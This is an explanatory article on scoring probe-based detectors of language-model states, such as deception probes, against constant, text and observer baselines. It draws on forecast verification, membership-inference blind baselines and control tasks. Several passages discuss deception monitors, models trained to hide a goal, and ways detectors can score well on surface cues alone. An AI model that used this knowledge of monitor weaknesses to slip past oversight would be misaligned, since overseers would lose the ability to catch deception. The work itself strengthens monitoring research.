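# Fixed-reference baselines for testing probe-based detectors of model states

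## What is a fixed reference, and why compare a detector with one?

A fixed reference is a constant answer or simple rule that researchers score on the same cases as a detector, to see how much of the detector's score needs further explanation. The comparison is especially useful for probe-based detectors, which use the numbers inside a language model to detect a state of that model, such as whether it is lying, recognises a test, or is about to make a mistake. Nobody can observe these states directly, so the evidence for a detector is largely its score, and even a rule that always answers "honest" can score highly.

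### Activations, probes and labels

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at each layer. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a label from activations. A detector is a probe used to report whether the model is in a given state.

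Take a probe that flags deceptive transcripts. Its makers collect conversations, label each one deceptive (1) or honest (0), run the model over them and save the activations at a layer somewhere in the middle. The simplest probe has one weight for each number in the vector. For a transcript of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its score is

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

and training adjusts the weights *w* so that deceptive transcripts score high and honest ones low. A threshold turns the score into a verdict: above it, the detector raises a flag. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe this set-up along with several more elaborate ones. Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has put such probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. The attraction is cost. The model computes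 its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing, whereas a second language model of similar ability that read every conversation could double the bill.

Deception is hard to label reliably. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Labelling a transcript by that definition requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. Models seldom deceive unprompted, so experimenters often write a fictional scene that encourages lying, and it is then unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or just playing a role. These scenes also change the text the probe is tested on. If all the deceptive transcripts open with a scene about insider trading and all the honest ones with a request for a recipe, a probe can score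 perfectly by detecting the topic.

### Fixed, text and observer references

The simplest fixed reference gives the same answer for every input, usually the most common class, or the average if the detector predicts a number. If 950 of 1,000 transcripts are honest, always answering "honest" is right 95% of the time. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such a reference a "trivial predictor" in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, and their definition also includes fixed rules with no fitted parameters.

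Such rules suit detectors that must pick out a position. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, and when a run fails, a detector may have to name the step where it went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, score three "content-blind" rules, which always name the first, the middle or the last step. Where agents mostly fail by giving up, the last-step rule is right 67% to 96% of the time. For continuous text, the rule can be a fixed fraction of the length. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, trained a probe to find the point in a model's written reasoning after which its answer stays the same, so that the model could stop there. Their reference cuts all reasoning at the same fraction of its length, with settings from 50% to 95%, and the probe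 offered a better trade-off between accuracy and length at every setting. In anomaly detection, "fixed reference" instead means a stored profile of normal behaviour from which a detector measures distance.

A text reference is a classifier fitted to the visible text alone, or to simple features such as word counts or length. An observer reference is a different language model given the same text. Neither has access to the activations under study, but both use the content, so they can detect far more than a constant can. On the deception transcripts, a text reference would learn which words go with the deceptive label. An observer could detect that an answer contradicts a fact from three turns earlier. Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with an observer, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they prompted to judge the same requests.

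A constant is still a useful reference when a detector is also compared with a text reference. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports a deception probe's lead over a word-count classifier on Google's open Gemma 3 models. Both are scored by AUROC, the probability that a random deceptive transcript gets a higher score than a random honest one, with ties counting as half. On the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the word-count classifier scored below 0.5, which, as the paper acknowledges, inflates the probe's lead. A constant gives every transcript the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is exactly 0.5, which made it harder to beat than the word-count classifier on those two models.

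### The argument for the comparison

A detector's score is evidence that it reads a state only to the extent that the score exceeds what one can get without reading the state. Suppose the deception probe labels 95% of its 1,000 transcripts correctly. It may have found information about deception in the activations. Or 950 of the transcripts may be honest, and the probe may answer "honest" nearly every time. In that case, a constant answer of "honest" also scores 95%, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it reads deception.

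Different references control for different alternative explanations of a probe's score. A constant controls for the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the state is present. A position rule controls for labels that tend to fall in the same place. A text reference controls for telltale vocabulary, and an observer controls for anything a capable reader could work out from the transcript. If a probe beats the constant by 30 points but only matches the text reference, it has learned something about the transcripts, but possibly nothing beyond what the text already shows. A fixed reference is a good place to start because it has almost nothing to tune. Two laboratories that apply the same rule to the same cases get the same number, whereas a poorly trained text reference can make the probe look better than it is.

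In other cases, the text alone doesn't reveal the model's state. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one was trained to have the goal, so only that model is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a text-only classifier should score an AUROC near 0.5. The probe scored 0.995. It was trained mainly on a different kind of falsehood, statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, so it is less likely to have been merely telling the two models apart.

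Fields with a longer record give clearer evidence of how much of a published score a simpler method can reproduce. Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from deep-learning studies in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, build a simple baseline for each. They scaled the results so that the trivial predictor scored 0% and the published model 100%. The median baseline scored 95.5%, and the baselines matched or beat the published model on 12 of the 36 tasks. The 95.5% figure does not carry over to probes, because the tasks come from the physical and life sciences and the baselines were fitted models, some of them small neural networks.

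### Finley's tornado forecasts

The first clear case is from meteorology. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental forecasts, twice a day, for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Each one stated whether conditions favoured tornadoes. In July Finley published the results, with overall accuracy above 95%. The article had no table of hits and misses, but Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled its figures into one:

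| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes and 2,680 quiet periods, so he was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. A forecaster who wrote "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without "any study of the meteorological record", and would have made 51 mistakes compared with Finley's 95.

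Finley's forecasts were still far from worthless. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts, against a base rate of under 2%, and those forecasts caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while Gilbert's constant forecast catches none. The constant was more accurate because percentage correct counts false alarms and missed tornadoes equally, and Finley had 72 false alarms but only 28 hits. Within months, Gilbert and the logician C. S. Peirce had each proposed a measure that gives the constant a score of zero. Finley's forecasts scored 0.216 on Gilbert's measure and 0.523 on Peirce's, both early versions of what forecasters now call skill scores. Gilbert's constant therefore shows that 96.6% accuracy is not evidence of skill here, but it does not show that Finley had no skill. Whether a detector beats its reference can depend on the choice of score.

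### Blind baselines for membership inference

Membership inference is the task of telling whether a given text was in a model's training data. People want to do this to measure privacy leaks, trace copyrighted material, or check whether a model has already seen a test's questions. The methods, known as attacks, mostly use a model's outputs, such as the probabilities it assigns to the words of a text, and need no probe. But their scores, like a probe's, are supposed to show that something in the model distinguishes training text from other text.

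To test a membership inference attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). For most large models they cannot draw both at random from one pool, so they assemble the two sets afterwards. The WikiMIA dataset uses Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried "blind" classifiers, which never query the model, on eight such datasets. One classifier, which is nearly a fixed rule, extracts every date in the text and labels the text a member if the latest date falls before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, it identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. A classifier fitted to word counts, which is a text reference,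 identified 94.7%.

On each of the eight datasets some blind classifier came out ahead:

| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | members caught at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all months against one | members caught at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
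| arXiv, one month against the next | members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | members caught at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | members caught at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these margins are tiny, and on Temporal Wiki or the month-by-month papers it is safer to say "no worse" than "better", though even a tie is enough for the argument. The larger gaps come from details that nobody planned. Members and non-members in the Gutenberg dataset were matched by publication date, but Project Gutenberg had changed the header it adds to its books, including a link ending that went from .htm to .html, and a classifier could use those changes to tell the two groups apart.

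Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that if members and non-members come from the same distribution in equal numbers, an attack on a model that holds no information about its training data cannot exceed 50% accuracy, so any accuracy above that must come from the model. If the two groups differ in some other way, an attack can reach 100% accuracy without using the model. They give the example of a dataset in which someone has added "The quick, brown fox jumps" to the start of every training text. An attack that looks for the phrase will be nearly perfect but will reveal nothing about the model.

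Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, repeated the test with a newer type of attack, which gives the model the opening of a text, samples many continuations, and measures how far these agree with the real continuation or with one another. On WikiMIA, a blind word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.970, compared with 0.52 for recovery of the real continuation. The second dataset, MIMIR, is better matched because it draws members from the training part of the Pile, a public corpus, and non-members from its test part. A date rule fell to 0.556 there, but the word-count classifier still reached 0.646, and adding the recovery score to it raised the AUROC by only 0.009, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The 0.646 suggests that MIMIR's two groups are not quite identically distributed, although Maricato describes them that way. One reason, offered by Wang and colleagues, is that the dataset's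 makers removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, which changes what sort of text remains.

The same study found leaks that the overall comparison had missed. For each of 500 training documents containing an email address or telephone number, Maricato gave Pythia-6.9B the text just before it and sampled 32 continuations. For 83 documents (16.6%), the model produced the exact address or number, but not after an unrelated opening. This control rules out strings that the model produces whatever the prompt. It is less effective at ruling out addresses that could be guessed from a name in the preceding lines, but guessing is unlikely to account for all 83. An attack can thus fail to beat a blind classifier on average even though the model reproduces text from particular documents word for word.

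With better-matched data, the reference drops to chance and any remaining signal is easier to interpret. Because developers shuffle the training data beforehand, Wang and colleagues could take what was in effect a half-trained model and compare texts from before that point in the sequence with texts from after it. Their blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. The attacks scored about the same, from 0.487 to 0.513 across five Pythia models, and none scored significantly above chance.

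Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got a different result on the OLMo 2 models, whose full training data is public. They matched members and non-members in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality, and removed non-members that shared long strings with the training data. A word-count classifier then averaged an AUROC of 0.50, while the best attacks averaged 0.68. One of these, which is also among the simplest, compares the probability the model assigns to a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the attacks' AUROCs changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attack's 0.18 margin over chance on the matched data. The word-count classifier's 0.50 rules out differences in vocabulary but not every difference in the text, so some of the 0.18 may still come from something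 other than membership. The compression-based attack's results also varied by training phase. It averaged 0.59 on text from the main phase, much closer to the null result on Pythia, and 0.78 on text from the later phase, which includes curated mathematics problems that are far easier to detect than anything else in the benchmark.

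## What does a fixed reference score, and how is the gain measured?

On the same 2,803 forecasts, Gilbert's constant forecast beat Finley on accuracy but scored zero on Peirce's measure. The score of a constant answer about transcripts also depends on the metric. Where one transcript in ten is deceptive, the highest score a constant answer can get is 0.90 on accuracy but only 0.18 on F1, another common metric. So researchers have to calculate the reference's score on the metric they are using before they subtract it from the detector's. For a constant, they need only the base rate, written *p* below.

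### Constant answers under each metric

If a state is present in a fraction *p* of cases, always answering "no" is right on every negative case and has accuracy 1 − *p*, while always answering "yes" has accuracy *p*. "No" is therefore the better constant answer for any state present in fewer than half the cases.

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive, with recall, the share of positive cases that the detector flags. It is their harmonic mean. Always "no" flags nothing, so its recall and its F1 are zero. Always "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, which gives

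$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A constant that labels every example positive has an F1 of 0.67 on a dataset that is half positive, so a probe that scores 0.67 on such a dataset does no better than the constant.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall on positive cases and recall on negative cases. A constant prediction has a recall of 1 on one class and 0 on the other, so its balanced accuracy is always 0.5. Its AUROC is also 0.5.

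Average precision summarises how precision changes as the threshold falls and recall rises. A constant score allows only one useful threshold, which flags everything, so precision there is *p*, the share of cases that are positive. Random scores also give *p* on average. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding film shots that join smoothly, includes a simulation of this. With 10,000 random scores and 1,000 repeats, average precision was 0.2 when 20% of the cases were positive and 0.8 when 80% were. An average precision of 0.8 is therefore far better than chance in the first case but no better than chance in the second.

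Some detectors output a probability, and for these the usual metrics measure error, so lower is better. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A constant probability *q* scores

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The best constant is therefore the base rate, with a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). Log loss is the average of −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is also lowest at *q* = *p*, where it equals the entropy of *p*. Always predicting "no" (*q* = 0) would give an infinite log loss if the data included any positive case.

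| Metric | Best constant | Its score | At *p* = 0.1 | At *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "no", if *p* < 0.5 | 1 − *p* | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F1 | "yes" | 2*p*/(1 + *p*) | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | either | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | any | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | any | *p* | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | *p* | −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) | 0.33 | 0.69 |

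The last term of the Brier formula matters in practice because researchers often train probes on balanced data and test them where the state is rare. If they also take the constant from the training data, it is 0.5. On test data with a base rate of 0.1, this constant scores 0.25, while a constant of 0.1 would score 0.09. The detector then has a much easier reference to beat.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) compares several of these metrics and some related ones. Balanced accuracy, called macro recall in the paper, is the only one with all five of the properties tested, including independence from the base rate. Accuracy and weighted F1 are the only two with no correction for chance. Macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, has a partial correction, so the fixed reference's score still has to be calculated for each base rate. Always answering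 "no" gets a macro F1 of 0.47 at a base rate of 0.1 and 0.33 at a base rate of 0.5.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 transcripts, 100 are deceptive, and two probes each catch 60 of those 100. The first probe also flags 5% of the 900 honest transcripts, which is 45 false alarms. The second flags 8% of them, or 72.

| | Always "no" | Probe with 5% false positives | Probe with 8% false positives |
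|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.900 | 0.915 | 0.888 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.775 | 0.760 |
| F1 | 0 (always "yes": 0.182) | 0.585 | 0.517 |
| Precision | none flagged | 0.571 | 0.455 |

The second probe loses to the constant on accuracy and beats it comfortably on balanced accuracy and F1. To see why, start from the 900 transcripts that "no" gets right. Every hit adds one correct answer and every false alarm removes one, so the first probe ends at 900 + 60 − 45 = 915 and the second at 900 + 60 − 72 = 888. In general the gain in accuracy is

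$$p \times \text{recall} - (1-p) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

which is positive only if more than half of the detector's flags are correct. Here the break-even false-positive rate is 60/900, or 6.7%.

The second probe has signal even though it loses on accuracy. Of the 132 transcripts it flags, 60 (45%) are deceptive, compared with under 5% of those it passes. A reviewer who read 132 transcripts drawn at random would find only about 13 deceptive ones. If a false alarm is as bad as a missed deception, anyone who treats each flag as a verdict would do better to ignore this probe, but few people who monitor a model for deception would weigh the two errors equally.

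Balanced accuracy has the opposite weakness of staying at 0.76 however rare deception becomes, because it equals the accuracy the probe would have if half the transcripts were deceptive. If one transcript in 1,000 were deceptive, the second probe would still distinguish deceptive transcripts from honest ones equally well, but it would raise about 133 false alarms for every hit, too many for most reviewers.

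### The skill score

On accuracy the first probe gains 0.015 over the constant, and on balanced accuracy it gains 0.275. These numbers are hard to compare, because on accuracy the most that any detector could gain was 0.1 and on balanced accuracy it was 0.5. Weather forecasters solve this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{skill score} = \frac{S_{\text{detector}} - S_{\text{reference}}}{S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{reference}}}$$

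This is the formula in the Bureau of Meteorology's *Australian Water Information Dictionary*, which notes that the perfect score is usually 0 or 1. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* credits the definition to Murphy and Daan in 1985. A perfect detector gets a skill score of 1, and one that only matches the reference gets 0. The formula also works for error measures such as the Brier score, because the numerator and denominator change sign together. The skill score has no lower limit. The COMET Program's *Forecast Skill* (2008) gives the range of several such scores as minus infinity to 1.

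The first probe has a skill score of 0.15 on accuracy and 0.55 on balanced accuracy. The second has −0.12 and 0.52. The skill score for balanced accuracy equals recall minus the false-positive rate, which is Peirce's measure. Finley's 0.523 therefore corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.76, about the same as the second probe's. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, cautions in its guide to forecast verification that Peirce's measure depends mostly on the hit rate when events are rare, and may be more useful for common events.

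The idea of subtracting what an unskilled forecaster would get is a century older than the formula. As Murphy recounts, Gilbert asked how many tornadoes a random forecaster would hit with 100 tornado forecasts. The answer is 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8. Gilbert removed those lucky hits from Finley's 28 and also from the total number of tornadoes forecast or observed:

$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{100 + 51 - 28 - 1.8} = 0.216$$

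Peirce instead imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the forecasts and a random guesser the rest. Peirce's measure is the share of forecasts the infallible forecaster must have made to reproduce Finley's table. In 1888 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle applied Gilbert's correction to plain accuracy and got 0.355. Doolittle argued that the real mistake was averaging over tornado and no-tornado forecasts, and that removing chance from the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent". CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* lists Doolittle's 0.355, rounded to 36%, as the Heidke skill score, which machine-learning researchers know as Cohen's kappa.

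The choice of reference can change the sign of a skill score, even when the forecasts and the metric stay the same. Doolittle's 0.355 compares Finley's accuracy with that of a random guesser who forecasts tornadoes as often as Finley did. Finley got 44 fewer forecasts right than Gilbert's constant, which left room for only 51 more correct forecasts, so his skill score against it is −0.86. CAWCR advises that random chance is usually not the best reference in meteorology, and suggests the long-term average or persistence, the forecast that nothing will change. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores* describes the usual reference as a forecast that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare, scored on the same data as the forecast under test. A constant set to the base rate fits that description. The random guesser is less accurate than the constant because it raises false alarms that the constant avoids.

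### Simple baseline strength

The scale on which Ellington and colleagues placed their simple baselines is a ratio of the same kind, which they call simple baseline strength:

$$\text{SBS} = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{published}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

The published model's score replaces the perfect score, and the simple baseline replaces the detector. A high value therefore counts against the published model, and a value above 1 means that the baseline beat it. The ratio makes sense only if the published model beats the trivial predictor, which Ellington and colleagues assume.

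For a probe, the ratio shows how much of its lead over a constant the text alone can account for. If the constant has an AUROC of 0.50, a text reference 0.85 and the probe 0.90, the text reference's strength is 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. The ratio doesn't show how large the lead is. A probe that beats the constant by only 0.02 gives the same 87.5% if the text reference beats the constant by 0.0175, so the raw scores should appear beside the ratio.

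The mean ratio is more sensitive than the median to poor results. Across the 36 scientific tasks, the mean strength was 85.7%, about ten points below the median, because the baselines did badly on a few tasks, with six below 50%. The language model that built the baselines failed to produce usable predictions in 23 of 180 attempts. Counting those failures as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

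### Floor, ceiling and headroom

If the input does not contain enough information to determine the target, no probe on the activations can predict it perfectly, because the model computes its activations from that input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore measures a probe on a scale from what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict to what the full input can predict.

Garg's definitions use *R*², the share of a target's variance that a prediction explains. Let *T* be the target, *I* the full input, and *O* the restricted part of it that the researcher has chosen, such as the length of a text. The floor and the ceiling are

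$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid O])^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(T - \mathbb{E}[T \mid I])^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Each numerator is the average squared error that remains after the best possible prediction, which is the expected value of *T* given *O* or given *I*. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. Because *I* includes everything in *O*, it cannot be negative. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

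$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A constant reference is the special case in which *O* contains nothing. The best prediction is then the average of *T*, and the floor is zero. If the full input also determines the target exactly, the ceiling is 1 and *U* is the probe's *R*². Ordinary *R*² is therefore a skill score with a constant as its reference. For a yes-or-no target, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the constant's Brier score in the table above. Garg uses accuracy instead of *R*² when the target is a category.

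The floor can considerably change how a probe's score should be read. Garg probed scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on real variation between cells and partly on sequencing depth, which is roughly how much genetic material the instrument counted. The probe recovered similar shares of the headroom between floor and ceiling on two datasets, 57% and 52%, although its *R*² was 0.81 on the first and 0.57 on the second. Depth alone reached 0.60 on the first and 0.13 on the second, and the ceiling was 0.97 on both.

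With real data, researchers have to estimate both the floor and the ceiling by fitting predictors to *O* and to *I*. If either predictor is too weak, its estimate is too low, which makes *U* too high. Garg could not estimate most ceilings for published language-model probes because the predictor would need knowledge that the probe's training set does not contain, such as whether a statement is true. Setting the ceiling to 1 can only lower a positive *U*, but the floor may still be too low, so Garg treats these values as approximate.

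### When the ratio breaks down

Headroom is small when the simple inputs already predict the target or when even the full input cannot. Dividing by a small headroom magnifies every error. A change of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy moves *U* by 0.02 when the headroom is 0.5, but by 0.33 when it is 0.03.

Garg ran into this problem with published probes that read a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. A classifier fitted to the words of the conversations scored between 0.92 and 0.98, leaving a headroom of 0.02 to 0.08. The resulting values of *U* ranged from −1.17 to 0.27. The lowest came from an education probe that scored 0.93 against a floor of 0.97, a shortfall larger than the whole headroom. The highest came from the gender probe, which scored 0.94 against a floor of 0.92. The 95% confidence interval for that floor ran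 from 0.89 to 0.94, and moving the floor across it takes *U* from about 0.45 to zero. Garg compares the raw scores in these cases and finds that the best probes matched the text classifier to within its margin of error.

The ratio also fails when the estimated floor is well below chance. A true floor is never below chance, because a constant always scores at least chance, but a fitted text classifier can learn a cue that predicts the wrong answer on new data. Garg trained a classifier on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one number is smaller than another. A statement that ninety-something is larger than another number is usually true, and the matching "smaller" statement is usually false. The classifier got every test statement wrong, scoring 0.00, while a published truth probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 0.55. With 0.00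 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, *U* would be 0.55, which would suggest that the probe had recovered over half of the available information, although it scored only 0.05 above chance. Garg does not compute *U* in such cases and compares the probe with both chance and the classifier. A floor only slightly below chance can result from estimation noise alone.

### When 0.5 is the wrong reference for AUROC

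A constant score has an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate. This value is a safe zero point only if nothing else that a detector could pick up correlates with the labels.

Suppose a test set combines 500 transcripts from an insider-trading scenario, 90 of them deceptive, with 500 ordinary chats, 10 of them deceptive. A rule that scores every insider-trading transcript 1 and every chat 0 cannot separate deceptive from honest transcripts within either source. Its AUROC on the combined set is still 0.72, because the insider-trading scenario contains 90% of the deceptive transcripts and only 46% of the honest ones. CAWCR warns about the same effect in weather forecasting, where pooling dissimilar regions or seasons can make forecasts look more skilful than they are. Ellington and colleagues allow a separate trivial predictor for each predefined group in a task, which is the right kind of reference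 for this problem.

Time can have the same effect. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors designed to detect faults, such as a stuck engine, while a program lands a simulated spacecraft. The detectors use the recorded flight rather than the program's activations, but the scoring problem is the same. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, every fault began at step 166, and the labels marked all later steps as anomalous. Mittag and colleagues then applied the same labels to flights with no fault. A detector that responded only to faults should have scored about 0.5. But a detector that measures how quickly similar flight paths drift apart scored 0.812 (95% confidence interval 0.761 to 0.865), and five others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

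The detectors had picked up the ordinary difference between the start of a flight and the rest of it. With these labels, a rule that outputs the step number would have an AUROC of exactly 1 on every flight, so the step number is the fixed reference that matters here. Comparing against a constant would not expose the problem. Position causes the same problem when a detector has to identify a step in an agent's run. The bias can also lower AUROC. A detector that scores each state by how unusual it is had an AUROC of 0.376 on the fault-free flights, so for that detector a raw AUROC of 0.5 would have been a sign of some ability.

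Mittag and colleagues correct for this in two ways. The simpler one subtracts the fault-free score from the raw score and adds 0.5. For the path-drift detector, whose raw AUROC averaged 0.901 across nine kinds of fault, this gives about 0.59. But subtraction penalises good detectors too. With a fault-free score of 0.812, even a perfect detector would score 0.688. They treat the adjusted score as a diagnostic and rely mainly on the second method, which compares each step after the fault with the same step of a matching fault-free flight, so the clock gives no advantage. Under this method, the path-drift detector fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance, while a detector that predicts the spacecraft's next state and measures the error fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

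## How is a fair comparison designed?

Mittag and colleagues' path-drift detector looked strong against a constant but was close to chance against a matching fault-free flight. The right reference depends on the claim the detector's score is meant to support. It should be the best score one could expect if that claim were false.

### Matching the reference to the claim

Someone who claims only that a probe is worth running should compare it with whatever they would run otherwise, such as a simple rule or a second language model. A claim that the activations contain information about deception requires a comparison with at least a text reference, because even a probe that had learned only the topic would beat a constant. A claim that activations reveal something no outsider could work out requires a comparison with a capable observer.

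*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared one probe with references at most of these levels. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times on every token. It worked on logic puzzles, and the probe used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. On 412 held-out answers that had not yet stated a conclusion, the probe's AUROC was 0.758.

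| Reference | Rival explanation it removes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the base rate | 0.500 |
| Model's confidence in the 48 tokens | the model is visibly unsure | 0.515 |
| Proof depth and prompt length | some puzzles are harder | 0.686 |
| Word-based classifier | telltale vocabulary | 0.641 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text | anything this reader can work out from the words | 0.770 |

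The table omits answer length because Kirin cut every answer at the same point, so a rule based on length could not tell them apart. The probe scores far above the model's own confidence but level with DeBERTa. The size of any lead depends on the choice of observer. Kirin also fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored only 0.552, and a comparison with that observer alone would have put the probe 0.206 ahead. DeBERTa's score is fragile because only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong. It fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each answer by the model's first conclusion instead of its last.

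Researchers can guard against a conveniently weak reference by naming several in advance and requiring the detector to beat the best of them. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, did this for a probe that judges whether a case breaks a written rule. Their seven references included a word-based classifier, text length and the model's own yes-or-no verdict. The probe had to beat the strongest reference in at least 12 of 20 regulatory domains, but did so in 11. An earlier version of the calculation had accidentally left out one reference, a direction in the activations that tracks positive and negative sentiment in film reviews. That reference was the strongest of the seven in 14 domains. Requiring the probe to beat the strongest reference is slightly harsh, because the highest of seven noisy scores is often raised by chance, and the smallest domain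 had only 16 test pairs.

### Controls that use activations

Unlike the references above, some controls keep the activations and change something else, usually to find out how much of the score comes from the probe or from the way researchers fitted it.

The simplest baseline is a probe retrained on shuffled labels. It should score at chance on new data, and a higher score suggests that information has leaked between the training and test data. Kirin tried this on a separate task, in which a probe picks the best of several candidate answers. Probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33% to 42% of the time, although chance was 28%, and Kirin could not find the reason. The weakest probe beat its own shuffled version by 0.06, half its lead over chance.

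Shuffling cannot detect a probe that is powerful enough to memorise its task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for this. Their probes read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. The same words turn up in the test sentences, so a probe can do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity:

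| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the control as random labels for inputs, but each word must also keep the same label throughout. If every occurrence had its own random label, nothing the probes learned would carry over to the test sentences, and both would score at chance.

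Critics have questioned what control accuracy measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on such a task, and disputes the assumption that only the probe can be responsible. If only the probe were responsible, it should learn the control task equally well from any representation. Hewitt and Liang's own results suggest that selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

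The same idea works for position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and copied them, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. Some of the copied activations led to the right answer, and a probe had to predict which ones. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the reasoning. One of their controls shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. On Llama 3.1 8B, the control probe averaged an AUROC of 0.552 over 25 tasks and the real probe 0.836, so position explains little of the score. A table of success rates by position would be a more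 direct reference, because the control probe first has to recover the position from the activations.

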